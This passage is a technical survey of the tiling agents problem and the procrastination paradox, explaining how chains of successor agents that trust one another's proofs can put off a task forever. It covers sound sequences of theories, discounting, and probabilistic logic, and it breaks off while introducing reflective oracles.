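Vladimir Slepnev's *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* (2017) tests the finite case with a game. In each round, the agent receives a program and has a set number of computation steps to say what it returns. The agent must also supply the code of the agent for the next round. The steps are too few to run the program but more than enough to find a PA proof of the answer. The questions get harder each round, so the first agent can't solve them all in advance. The game ends after a fixed number of rounds, and the score is the number of correct answers.

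At the start of each round, Slepnev's agent, A, ignores the question and searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is consistent". Each proof must show that the game ends with a certain score if every copy of A leaves its decisions to a particular subprogram, B. A then runs the B with the highest proven score. One suitable B searches for a PA proof of the answer, gives that answer and names A as the successor.

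A can prove that this B wins every round. A chooses B without looking at the question, so every later copy of A makes the same choice. B's answers are correct as long as PA is consistent, because a consistent theory that contains PA can't prove a wrong answer about a run that ends. PA plus "PA is consistent" is therefore strong enough for A's proof, and the agent at the end of the game uses the same theory as the agent at the start.

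Slepnev thought this arguably met all the formal requirements but called it cheating, because A never has to trust a successor's judgement about anything new. A chooses a policy in the abstract, and every later copy repeats the calculation and gets the same result. It looked to him like a roundabout way of writing a program that reproduces its own code, though he couldn't say which principle would rule it out. A will also approve a few changes to itself, such as removing an inefficiency that doesn't affect the choice of B. Slepnev concluded that a better test would require real self-improvement, but he didn't know how to formalise that.

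The fixed number of rounds gives the game a final score, but the argument is the same for ten rounds or ten billion. A succeeds because it can predict exactly how its successors will use the stronger theory. One reply to the post proposed using the soundness schema for PA in a similar way and noted the same restriction. The builder would have to foresee every use its successor makes of the schema, which may rule out much of the self-improvement that people want from such agents.

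Slepnev's companion post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, describes a game with no fixed number of rounds. A program loses if it refuses an offer of chocolate or accepts a successor that loses. Suppose program X accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X never loses, then Y never loses". By Löb's theorem, X then accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

Slepnev's repair counts the steps to a loss. Refusing chocolate is losing in one step, accepting a program that refuses it is losing in two, and so on. X now accepts Y only if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and the same reasoning covers every later step. X can therefore accept a copy of itself, and the chain of successors can continue forever.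 Finiteness does help here, because any loss would have to happen after some finite number of steps, and the argument rules out each number in turn.

### Telling the agent that its line is finite

Suppose the designers of the agent with the unfiled report accept the finiteness argument and add to its knowledge that it will have only finitely many successors. Nothing changes, because T–0 already proves that the line of successors ends. In the nonstandard models that Pruss describes, a line that ends at a nonstandard depth counts as finite.

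Knowing a specific limit on the number of successors does change the agent's decision. If it learns that there will be at most 1,000, it can check ψ at every depth up to 1,000 and conclude that no agent in the line will find a failure and file the report. It then files the report itself, provided that an unfiled report is worse than the penalty of 1. The agent could also handle much larger limits. Pudlák codes a derivation by putting a 1 in front of a string of binary digits and reading the result as a number. With this coding, depths up to 10^120 correspond to derivations of fewer than 400 binary digits, or about 50 characters of text, and very few strings that short are derivations of anything.

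But a limit on the number of successors only settles questions about successors. The machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF keeps running after the last agent is gone. An agent that knows it will have at most 1,000 successors will still pay 10 for a ticket if it values the prize equally no matter when it comes or who is there to collect it.

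## Can trust in successors make an agent put off a task for ever?

The ticket buyer could avoid its losses by not making bets about set theory. But an agent that builds successors has to reason about what they will do, and its trust in them can lead it to make mistakes even without a bet or a special machine.

### A button that any agent may press

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button without penalty or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same source code.

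The agent considers leaving the button alone for now. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that waiting even longer is safe. Because it trusts its own later proofs, it concludes that the button will eventually be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

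The paradox applies to the design in which an agent departs from its fallback only when a suggester supplies a proof. Suppose the fallback is to press the button, which is worth 1. The suggester proposes waiting, and must prove that waiting is worth at least 1. At the next step the agent will either press the button or take an action it has proved to be worth at least 1. If the agent's theory proves its own soundness, the agent can conclude that this later proof will be correct. Waiting is therefore provably worth at least 1, so the agent waits.

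By Löb's theorem, though, such a theory is inconsistent. With ZFC instead, the suggester can't complete the proof, and the agent falls back on pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the paradox, and they warn that getting around the obstacle may bring the paradox back. The descending sequences do get around it, but their theories are consistent, so it isn't obvious that they have the same problem.

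### Why nobody presses

Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the procrastination paradox gives the proof of a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If a computable infinite sequence of theories S0, S1, S2 and so on is such that each theory contains PA and proves the full soundness schema for the next, then none of the theories is sound.

The proof imagines a line of agents. Agent 0 reasons in S0, agent 1 in S1, and so on, and they all follow one rule:

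press the button, unless your theory proves that a later agent will press it

Gödel's coding lets us express the rule in arithmetic, even though the rule looks circular because it refers to proofs about agents that follow the same rule. For each n, let L(n) be the statement "some agent after agent n presses".

S0 can prove L(0) in a few lines. If agent 1 presses, L(0) is true. If it doesn't, the rule implies that S1 proves L(1). S0 proves that S1 is sound, so L(1) is true. Any agent that comes after agent 1 also comes after agent 0, so L(0) is true in this case too.

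The same argument works for every agent in the line. Each theory proves that a later agent will press, so by the rule no agent presses. The statements L(0), L(1), L(2), ... are all false, and each theory in the sequence proves one of them.

The argument uses trust only in the step from "S1 proves L(1)" to "L(1) is true". It also assumes that S0 can describe the whole sequence of theories, because L(0) is about all the later agents, so the sequence has to be computable, or at least definable in arithmetic. A line of programs meets this condition, since each program must be able to work out what its successor will be.

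We already knew that T–0 proves a false statement about ZF. The theorem shows that even a cleverer design cannot limit its false theorems to things that no agent will ever care about. In any such design, the theories prove something false about what a line of agents will do, and agents that follow the rule act on it.

But if the theories were sound, some agent would press. Suppose none did. Then agent 0 didn't press, so S0 proves that a later agent will. Since S0 is sound, a later agent does press, which contradicts the supposition.

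No real agent can search all possible proofs before it decides, so suppose each agent limits the length of the proofs it considers. The proof of L(0) is short. In the T–n design, the agent at depth n also has to check the condition ψ(n), and the work this takes depends on the number of digits in n. A limit that grows moderately with the number of digits therefore lets every agent find its proof, and again nobody presses.

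If the limit stays fixed, only finitely many proofs fit within it, so only finitely many agents can have one, and all the others press. L(0) is therefore true. But if the limit is generous, more than 10^120 agents may come before the first one that presses. Agent 0 then correctly believes that somebody will press the button, even though it stays unpressed in any physical future.

### Pressing at a nonstandard time

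When the agents' search has no limit, each agent with an ordinary number fails to press because it has found a proof, and PA can verify that the proof exists. T–0 therefore proves, for each ordinary number n, that agent n doesn't press. It also proves that some agent does press, so in any model of T–0 the agent that presses has a nonstandard number.

For the T–n theories, ψ first fails in the model at a nonstandard depth d. Every agent before d trusts the next theory, has the proof and waits, but the agent at d has only PA and so does not wait.

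If PA proved that some agent after depth d presses, it would also prove that some later agent's theory is consistent, because an agent presses only when its theory fails to prove something, and a theory that fails to prove something is consistent. That theory contains PA, so PA would prove its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, be inconsistent. But T–0 proves that PA is consistent, so PA is consistent in the model. The agent at depth d therefore has no proof that a later agent will press, and it presses.

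Inside the model, then, all the waiting was justified. Among the ordinary numbers there is no such depth, and the button stays unpressed.

Agent 0 makes its mistake at step 0, before it has built any successor, even though the argument from finiteness is right that no agent will ever reach depth d. It finds a proof of ordinary length, believes the conclusion and leaves the button alone. If the world ended a moment later, the button would be unpressed because of that one decision. Successors could correct the mistake, but each has the same reason not to.

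### What happens when time runs out

A real line of agents will end, and whether the paradox still arises depends on what the agents can prove about that ending.

Suppose first that there is a deadline, because the line has only 1,000 agents, numbered 0 to 999, and every agent can prove this. Agent 999 knows that it has no successor. Its theory is consistent, so it doesn't prove that a later agent will press the button, and it presses. Agent 998 can prove that agent 999's theory is consistent and therefore that agent 999 will press, so it leaves the button alone. All the earlier agents do the same, for the reason that agent 0 had in the endless case, but here they are right that a later agent will press. The agents don't mind when the button is pressed, so waiting until the last possible moment does no harm.

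Now suppose the line of agents will end, but no agent knows in advance when. Each agent has a fuel gauge that shows whether there is enough fuel for another step. An agent whose gauge reads "enough" can prove it will have a successor. That successor will either find the gauge on "empty" and press, or find it on "enough" and face the same choice. By the usual argument, the agent waits. The agent that finds the gauge on "empty" knows it is the last, so it presses.

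So the agents don't need a date, as long as they get a warning in time to do the task. If the task took ten steps and the gauge gave only one step's warning, an agent couldn't prove that a later agent would have time to finish, so it would have to start at once.

Suppose the agents have no gauge and assume that there will always be a next step, as the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's example does. They then reason exactly as in the endless case. If the power fails after 500 steps, 500 agents have waited and the task is not done, so the failure can occur even in an ordinary finite line of agents.

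The failure requires both the false assumption about the power supply and the trust in successors. An agent that made the same assumption but reasoned in ZFC would have pressed at step 0, because it could not have proved that a later agent would press.

As with the unfiled report, telling these agents that a last step will come doesn't help if each can still prove that its own step is not the last. Agent 0 is then sure that the line of agents will end, but also that it needn't act yet.

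The third possibility is that somebody may switch the agent off. Suppose there is a small chance of this before every step, and the agents know it. Agent 0 can no longer prove that agent 1 will run. Its proof of L(0) had two cases, one in which agent 1 presses the button and one in which it doesn't. Now there is a third, in which agent 1 never runs and nobody presses the button. The proof fails, so agent 0 presses the button.

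Fallenstein and Soares's formalism can account for shutdown, because it includes a probability that the agent will not observe and act at the next step, and a value for what happens then. Suppose that probability is one in a million and the value is 0 if the button is still unpressed. Waiting is then worth at most 0.999999, while pressing is worth 1. The agent can prove this however much it trusts its successors, and if its theory is consistent, it can't also prove that waiting is worth at least 1. A chance of shutdown has much the same effect as discounting, which makes an agent value a result less the later it comes.

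If the agents can prove that nobody will switch them off before step 1,000, but that somebody might at any time afterwards, they wait until step 1,000 and then press the button.

The paradox depends on each agent being able to prove that another agent will follow it, able to press the button and reasoning in a sound theory. The actual length of the line doesn't matter. Agent 0 presses the button even if the danger never materialises and its line of successors would have gone on for ever, while the agents that ignored their power supply had only 500 steps and put off pressing at every one.

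Few real agents could prove from accurate assumptions that they will still be running tomorrow. This is a better defence against endless delay than the finiteness of the universe, but it works only if the designers include the risk of shutdown in the agent's model of the world. An agent whose model assumes there will always be a next step is not protected by the fact that its hardware will eventually fail.

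### The missing base case

A natural objection is that the agents' reasoning is an induction with no base case. Agent 0 relies on agent 1, which relies on agent 2, and so on, and no agent gives an independent reason to think that the button will be pressed. On this view, the solution is to make the order of successors well-founded, meaning that every chain of successors ends. The order may be well-founded because the universe is finite, or because the first agent chose such an order and built it in. Either way, there is a last agent, which presses the button.

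This describes the problem well. *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, which extends the descending sequences to definitions of truth, likewise describes them as creating an illusion of self-trust through a chain of trust that isn't well-founded. But the agents' inferences are valid, since S0's proof of L(0) follows from S0's axioms by ordinary logic. The problem is in the axioms, because the soundness schema allows S0 to accept whatever S1 proves regardless of how S1 proves it, so S0's proof doesn't have to specify where the chain begins.

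A finite universe is not enough, so the first half of the proposed cure is mistaken. The line of agents that lost power after 500 steps was well-founded, and it still failed. The agents also have to know that the line will end, and the last agent has to recognise that it is the last.

In the finite tower that ends at plain ZFC, the agents at the higher levels may leave the button to their successors, but the agent at level 0 can't prove that a successor would press it, so it presses the button itself. However, a finite tower puts a fixed limit on the number of rewrites, which the descending sequences were meant to remove.

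Logicians have found a similar boundary in theories that don't involve agents. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) studies families of theories that can refer to themselves and to one another. Given a few mild further assumptions, a theory is untrue if it has axioms that express its own truth and axioms that identify a specific program that lists its theorems. Alexander constructs families of true theories that only just avoid this combination, including some that refer to one another along a well-founded order. A self-modifying agent can easily identify the program by reading its own code, so it has to be careful about the axioms for its own truth.

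However, well-foundedness isn't necessary. Suppose that every agent in an endless line reasons in ZFC. An agent presses only if ZFC fails to prove something, so a ZFC proof that a later agent will press would also prove that ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, no such proof exists, and agent 0 presses at once.

Agents in an endless line can even place some trust in their successors. Łełyk and Walsh record that Gaifman asked whether a computable sequence of theories could descend for ever in consistency strength. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that it can, even if every theory in it is sound. Fallenstein built such a sequence for agents, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. As we saw above, sound theories guarantee that somebody presses the button. So trust can descend without end and do no harm, provided that the agents don't trust everything their successors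 prove. In particular, an agent must not accept "somebody will press it later" merely because its successor can prove it.

### Does an endless problem need a right answer?

In his Alignment Forum comments (*All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*), Daniel Dewey doubts that agents could endlessly leave a task to their successors in real life, and asks for a finite case in which this leads to bad actions. He also asks whether infinity itself is the cause, since similar paradoxes arise wherever agents can wait as long as they like. In a later comment, he says that part of him finds it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems, because many ways of reasoning fail on them and they seem unlikely to come up. He adds that this is less a judgement about the problem's importance than a sign of how much argument people like him may need to be persuaded.

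The agents that lost power after 500 steps are a finite case, but only because their model left out the power supply. Dewey's doubt about infinity is harder to dismiss because it does apply to another puzzle with the same name.

In that puzzle, pressing the button at step t gives a reward of t. Each step is better than the one before, so an agent that always waits for something better never presses and gets nothing. This can happen even if the agent has only true beliefs and trusts nobody. There is no best time to press, so it does seem unreasonable to demand that an agent find one.

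With the original button, by contrast, the agent can achieve everything it could want by pressing at step 0. It misses this very easy solution because it believes something false about its successors.

The same changes also affect the two puzzles differently. A sound theory solves the original puzzle but doesn't help with the growing-reward one. If there is a 1% chance of shutdown before each step, the agent with the original button presses immediately. With the growing reward, the agent should wait until step 99, because before then a 99% chance of t + 1 is worth more than a certain t.

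A simpler repair is to have the agent press whenever pressing now and pressing later are equally good. This works for the original button, because the agent can't do better than press at step 0, but it fails if pressing later is always slightly better. Suppose that pressing at step 0 loses a hundredth of the button's value, and that this loss halves with each step of delay. Then there is never a tie to break, and again there is no best time to press.

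If agents with sound theories follow the rule, one of them eventually presses, and they lose at most a hundredth of the value. Agents that reason in the S theories never press and lose all of it. Even without a perfect answer to the infinite problem, we can still prefer the agents with sound theories.

Dewey also gives the best reason he knows for taking the paradox seriously, which he credits to Nate Soares. Even in the endless case, a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now. If our formal agents don't reach the same conclusion, we haven't captured how people reason about such situations, and we should do so before placing much confidence in an AI's reasoning.

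Someone who looks at the whole sequence of steps from outside can see that they are all alike, so whatever stops the agent from pressing the button now will stop it at every later step. People in the middle of putting something off are often worse at noticing this. Slepnev's agent takes the outside view, since it picks one policy for all its later copies, and it could easily prove that if every copy waits, none will ever press the button. An agent that reasons in S0 can't apply this argument to itself and its successors, because S0 proves that some later agent will behave differently.

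In a reply to Dewey, Jessica Taylor agrees that the problem is infinite buck-passing. Taylor expects one could probably prove that agents behave optimally if they discount the future, but isn't sure we would want them to discount it. Taylor asks whether a wonderful human civilisation that eventually died out could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that continued indefinitely.

Taylor treats the button mainly as a test of proposed solutions to the tiling problem, and an endless line of AIs in which each trusts the next fails that test. Taylor points out that we can build agents that do press the button, but they lack the trust in their successors that we wanted.

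## Which goals can safely be handed down an endless line of successors?

Pressing the button eventually is an awkward goal because no single step counts as failing at it. An agent that waits hasn't failed yet, since a successor could still press the button. Suppose instead that the button launches a missile and the agents' goal is that nobody ever presses it. This goal can fail only at a particular step, when a particular agent presses the button.

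Computer scientists call a goal of the form "something bad never happens" a safety goal, and one of the form "something good eventually happens" a liveness goal. Keeping the missile on the ground is a safety goal, and pressing the original button is a liveness goal.

Suppose each agent acts only if its theory proves that nobody will launch the missile afterwards. If the theory is consistent and its description of the world is accurate, the proof is reliable, because its conclusion is a "never" statement. Even T–0 is good enough for this goal.

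Endless delay isn't a danger either, because the missile goal contains no task that must eventually be done and could be left to a successor. Each agent has to refrain at its own step, even if it has a proof that later agents will refrain.

Many liveness goals turn into safety goals once they have a deadline. Watching the first 1,000 steps is enough to tell whether somebody presses the button by step 1,000. "Every request gets an answer within ten steps" means that no request ever waits longer than ten steps. The drawback is that an answer at step 11 then counts for no more than no answer.

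A pure safety goal has a different drawback, because an agent can often meet it by doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares accept this. They aim for a system that is, in AI researcher Ben Goertzel's words, "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". They rely on the proof requirement to keep the system from being destructive, with "do nothing" as a possible fallback, and on the suggester, which nobody has to trust fully, to make it beneficial.

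### A sequence of sound theories

An agent that uses T–0 can be trusted with the missile, but it still falsely believes that ZF is inconsistent and still buys tickets on the ZF machine. It makes these mistakes because it trusts everything its successor proves. A safety goal requires trust only in "never" statements, and a theory can provide that trust without proving anything false.

Fallenstein describes a sequence of such theories, the product of work with Paul Christiano, another contributor to MIRI's 2013 workshops. Call the theories C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on, to keep them apart from the T–n theories. C(n) is PA plus a single axiom:

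if ψ(n), then C(n+1) is consistent

Here ψ(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA can check ψ(n) for any particular n, so each theory proves outright that the next one is consistent.

The argument that showed T–0 is consistent, carried out inside ZFC, also shows that all the C theories are consistent if ZFC is. The only change is to the finite tower in the argument, whose levels are now PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", PA plus the consistency of that theory, and so on up to C(0).

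C(n) is also sound. Its only axiom that doesn't belong to PA is that C(n+1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds. We have just seen that C(n+1) is consistent, so this axiom is true. The axioms of PA are true too, so all the theorems of C(n) are true.

The same step fails for the T–n theories. Each theory's axioms include the claim that the next theory is sound, so to show that T–0's axioms are true we would first have to show that T–1 is sound, which requires showing that T–2 is sound, and so on without end. Consistency avoids this regress because the argument inside ZFC establishes it separately.

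C(0) doesn't prove that ZFC is inconsistent, because the earlier argument about T–0 doesn't apply to it. That argument inferred "ZF is inconsistent" from "the next theory proves that ZF is inconsistent". But "ZF is inconsistent" is an "eventually" statement, since it says that a search for a contradiction will succeed, and C(0) has no axiom that lets it accept such a statement from C(1).

The construction doesn't need ZFC. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) could instead be the statement that n does not code a contradiction in C(0). The theories are then consistent as long as every theory is consistent in the tower PA, PA plus "PA is consistent", and so on. This assumption is much weaker than the consistency of set theory.

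In any version, PA can prove for each individual n that C(n) proves the next theory consistent, but it can't prove this for all n at once. If it could, the theories would be inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh note that this limit applies to every computable sequence of consistent theories of this kind.

### Trusting what a successor proves about "never"

An agent can infer a good deal from the consistency of its successor's theory. Suppose an agent that uses C(0) learns that its successor has proved, in C(1), that a certain reactor never overheats. C(0) proves that C(1) is consistent, and the reasoning from a theory's consistency to the truth of the "never" statements it proves is simple enough for PA. The agent can therefore conclude that the reactor never overheats.

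It can also reason this way before the successor has proved anything, and for all "never" statements together.

Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world". The goal has the right form if a finite calculation can determine whether the world still exists at time t, which is possible if the world is computable and only a bounded amount of computation can happen before t. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in C(1) of "if I take this action, nothing ever destroys the world". A finite calculation can also determine whether the successor takes the action, so the whole conditional is a "never" statement and the builder can accept it. The successor can reason in the same way about C(2), and the line can continue without end.

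The agents lose a little proof strength at each step. C(0) proves everything that C(1) proves, and it also proves that C(1) is consistent, which C(1), being consistent, can't prove. The one axiom that C(1) adds to PA says that no number has a certain computable property. C(0) can derive an axiom of this form from C(1)'s consistency.

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) directed readers to a post by Fallenstein for discussion of the workshop's results. A commenter there objected that any computable sequence of theories collapses into a single computable theory, so there was never any hope that such a sequence would be useful. This looks like a reason not to bother with the later theories.

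Fallenstein agreed that the first theory in these sequences already contains the rest, but argued that the existence of a stronger theory can't be a reason not to use a weaker one. Any theory F is weaker than F plus "F is consistent", so that rule would exclude every theory, including PA. Fallenstein also pointed out that an agent using the first theory can build an agent that uses the second, but not one that uses the first.

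Agent 0 learns no new theorems from C(1), and if it only wanted to prove things, it could ignore the rest of the sequence. It needs C(1) because it has to give its successor some theory, and it can't prove that C(0) is consistent.

The total loss is also small. Logicians measure a theory's strength by assigning it an ordinal, and the ordinals never rise along this sequence. No sequence of ordinals can fall for ever, so they must eventually stop changing. An agent that starts beyond that point can have any number of successors, all with theories of equal strength by this measure. Fallenstein thought it likely that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, in which case the agents could start anywhere.

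### How much more trust is possible?

With these theories, agent 0 can't use its successor's proofs to justify leaving the original button to that successor. If agent 1 proves that a later agent will press the button, agent 0 can't infer that one will, because C(0) doesn't cover statements of that form.

But trust can go one step further than it does in the C theories. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) gives a computable sequence of theories, over a base weaker than PA, in which each theory is 1-consistent (it proves no false "eventually" statement) and proves that the next one is too. The step after that is 2-consistency, which rules out false theorems of the form "there is a case in which such-and-such never happens". As Łełyk and Walsh report, there is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next.

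The button example shows why the limit falls there. When agents search for proofs without a time limit, an agent presses only if its theory never proves that a later agent presses. "A later agent presses" then means that some later agent never finds such a proof, which is exactly the form of statement that 2-consistency covers. If each theory could accept statements of this form whenever the next theory proved them, every agent would prove that a later one presses, and no agent would press.

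If each agent has a computable time limit for its search, "a later agent presses" becomes an ordinary "eventually" statement. Agents in a 1-consistent sequence can accept it from one another, and may well wait. But they can't all wait, because their theories would then have proved a false "eventually" statement. Some agent must therefore fail to find its proof in time and press the button. So agents can hand a liveness goal down an endless line without endless delay, but the guarantee sets no deadline, and the agent that presses may come after 10^120 others.

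### Turning rewards into a "never" statement

Most agents would have to weigh rewards that arrive over time, so their goals are neither purely to avoid something nor to complete a single task. Fallenstein and Soares show that "this plan is at least as good as the fallback" can still be expressed as a statement that something never happens, if later rewards count for less.

Suppose each step brings an expected reward between 0 and 1, and we multiply that reward by the step's weight. The weights must add up to a finite total. With a discount of 0.9, for instance, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their total is 10. The suggester has to prove that the plan's total weighted reward over all steps is at least as large as the fallback's.

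As it stands, this compares two infinite sums. Fallenstein and Soares replace it with a comparison at every pair of cut-off steps T and T′:

the plan's weighted rewards up to T, plus all the weights after T ≥ the fallback's weighted rewards up to T′

The left side gives the plan the highest possible reward, 1, at every step after T. The right side gives the fallback the lowest possible reward, 0, at every step after T′. If the plan is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for every T and T′, because the left side is never below the plan's full total and the right side is never above the fallback's. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every T and T′, the plan's full total can't be smaller than the fallback's, because the total weight on the steps after T shrinks towards zero as T grows.

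If the rewards, the weights and the total of the weights are all computable fractions, a finite calculation can check the inequality for any one pair of cut-offs. The claim that the plan is at least as good then means that the inequality holds for every pair of cut-offs. A successor that uses C(1) can prove this, and an agent that uses C(0) can believe it.

The words "at least" matter because "strictly better" would be an "eventually" statement. It means that the plan's worst case beats the fallback's best case at some pair of cut-offs. An agent that required strict improvements from its successors would need more trust than the C theories give it.

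In the button example, suppose the reward is 1 at the step when an agent presses the button, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Pressing now is worth 1, pressing one step later is worth 0.9, and pressing ten steps later is worth about 0.35. Agent 0 may still trust that agent 1 will either press or do something at least as good. But agent 1 compares its options with pressing at its own step, which is worth only 0.9 to agent 0. Agent 0 can therefore conclude only that waiting is worth at least 0.9. It needs waiting to be worth at least 1, so it presses the button now.

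Arithmetic on the cut-offs gives the same result. A plan to wait for ever has earned nothing by step 21, and the weights after that add up to about 0.985, so even perfect rewards from then on couldn't match the 1 that the fallback earns by pressing immediately. If the plan is to wait one step and then press, the check first fails at a cut-off of 43, where the plan has earned 0.9 and the remaining weights add up to less than 0.1.

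No such calculation is possible without a discount. If a press is worth 1 whenever it comes, an agent that has waited a million steps can still get the full 1, so waiting never lowers its best case.

### The price of discounting

Any discount factor below 1, even one very close to 1, will make the agent press the button. But the same discount also applies to everything else the agent cares about.

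With a discount of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry more than 99% of the total weight. An agent with this discount will choose a civilisation that is 1% better for 44 steps and then dies out over one that lasts for ever. A milder discount only delays the extinction that the agent will accept. If a step is a year and the discount is 0.999999, a civilisation that flourishes for about 4.6 million years and then ends has 99% of the value of one that flourishes for ever.

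This worried Jessica Taylor in the exchange with Dewey. Some people may accept the trade because four and a half million years is a long time. Others will think that an agent that treats the end of everything as a 1% loss has the wrong goal, and that its designers chose that goal to make a proof work.

The designers can justify the discount more easily if it reflects a real risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance each year that everything ends, whatever the agents do. An agent that allows for this risk isn't neglecting the future. But if the risk falls fast enough over time, a civilisation has a real chance of lasting for ever, and its chance of surviving to any given year never drops below some fixed positive number. Weights based on these survival chances add up to infinity, so the argument with cut-offs fails in the case where the distant future matters most.

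Fallenstein and Soares present the discounted version as a partial solution. They say it leads to a result like their earlier one about self-modification, but with sound theories. They omit the full proof for lack of space, and conclude that a fully satisfying solution remains an open problem.

### Two ways to keep the same theory

In the C sequence each agent must hand its successor a slightly weaker theory. Two other proposals let a successor, or at least an assistant, use the same theory as the agent that built it.

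Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. The machine may act only if a statement A is true, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from relying on this report, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

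Weaver's remedy is to add a predicate, "assertible", which applies to a sentence that has a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The designers then allow the machine to act on "A is assertible" as well as on A, so it no longer needs to check the assistant's work.

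This doesn't bring back endless delay. Weaver proves that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. If no agent ever pressed the button, "a later agent presses" would be false, so no agent could have had permission to wait.

Suppose agents may wait if they prove either that a later agent presses or that this is assertible. Agent 0 knows that agent 1 will either press or have one of these proofs. From this it can conclude at most that it is assertible that it is assertible that a later agent presses. The argument for waiting fails because the rule permits only one "assertible". Permitting two would not help, because the conclusion would then have three.

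The extra layer also causes problems when no button is involved. For the same reason, when an agent wants to approve a successor with the same permissions, its conclusion about the successor's actions is one layer too deep. Weaver's system is therefore better suited to using another agent's theorems than to approving an endless line of equals.

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returns to Slepnev's game, in which a program must accept chocolate and accept only successors that will do the same. The natural definition of a good program is that every finite chain of successors starting from it accepts the chocolate. A program that accepts only provably good successors is itself good if its theory is sound, but by Löb's theorem it can't prove that it is good, so it rejects its own copy.

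Payor changes the definition so that a program is good if it accepts the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. A program that accepts the chocolate and accepts exactly those successors for which it finds such a proof trivially meets this definition, because its rule ensures that every successor it accepts has a proof. The program therefore accepts a copy of itself.

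The goal of accepting chocolate can safely be handed down as long as the theory is sound. In any chain of successors that starts with a good program, the first program accepts the chocolate, and there is a proof that the second is good. Since the theory is sound, the second really is good and accepts the chocolate too. The same reasoning applies to each later program in turn. Any refusal would have to come after finitely many steps, so this reasoning rules out a refusal anywhere in the chain.

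Payor calls the method brittle and says the idea had come up on LessWrong 13 years earlier. The program still rejects some harmless successors, such as one that accepts another program after proving only that a proof of that program's goodness exists. In general, it accepts successors because they give their reasons in the right form, not because it trusts its theory.

Payor's game concerns a safety goal, since the chocolate must never be refused. The same trick fails with the button. Suppose a program counts as good if it either presses the button or passes the choice to a successor that is provably good. A program that never presses and always passes the choice to its own copy is then good if and only if it is provably good. By Löb's theorem, it is provably good, so it passes the test in PA or any other sound theory that contains PA, and its copies pass the choice along for ever.

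The failure here comes from the new definition of "good", not from a false theorem. The theory correctly proves that the program meets the definition, but with the button, meeting it no longer guarantees what the designers wanted, because every program in a chain can meet it without any of them pressing the button.

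## Does the same failure arise when agents use probabilities and not proofs?

The agents so far rely on proofs, so Löb's theorem applies to them. An agent that weighs probabilities might avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares doubted that it could trust its successors as much as it trusts itself and still press the button. Their informal argument for waiting only requires an agent to trust its successor's reasoning, whatever form that reasoning takes.

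In 2013 Paul Christiano and three co-authors proposed a logic that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those same probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post, introduced it as a new approach to building successors that trust as much mathematics as the original. A year later Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox arises in this logic in almost the same form as in proof-based systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) gives the title of Fallenstein's report as "Procrastination in probabilistic logic".

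### Certain that a later agent will press

P(φ) is the probability an agent assigns to a sentence φ. An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly reaches a contradiction when it considers the sentence G, defined as "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would know this and be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be 1. But the agent would know this too and be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

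Christiano's logic avoids contradiction by leaving the agent's self-knowledge slightly imprecise. If a probability lies strictly between two fractions, the agent is certain that it does, but need not know the exact value. The sentence G states that P(G) is below 1. P(G) can be 1, in which case G is false. The agent is then certain that P(G) is below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. For all these beliefs to be true, the gap between P(G) and 1 would have to be greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, like 1 divided by a nonstandard number.

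In the button example, this oddity leads to a failure to act. Suppose all the agents share the same P, so no agent has to give its successor anything weaker. Each agent presses the button unless it is certain that a later agent will. As before, L(n) is the statement that some agent after agent n presses.

If P(L(1)) is less than 1, the agents are certain of this, so they are certain that agent 1 presses, and P(L(0)) is 1. If P(L(1)) is 1, then P(L(0)) is also 1, because L(1) implies L(0). The same argument works at every step, so every agent is certain that a later one will press, and therefore none of them presses.

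Requiring less than certainty doesn't help. Suppose agent n waits if it is at least 99% sure of L(n), the statement that a later agent will press. If P(L(1)) is below 0.99, the agents are certain that agent 1 presses, so P(L(0)) is 1. If P(L(1)) is at least 0.99, so is P(L(0)). Either way agent 0 waits, and by the same argument so does every later agent.

No real agent could use this logic, because its probabilities are not computable. But the failure does not come from proofs being all-or-nothing.

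### An oracle that lets everyone wait

Jessica Taylor gave a version of the paradox that doesn't use logic. It uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what randomised programs will output, even when those programs consult the device themselves. A program can query the oracle about whether another program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly at the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

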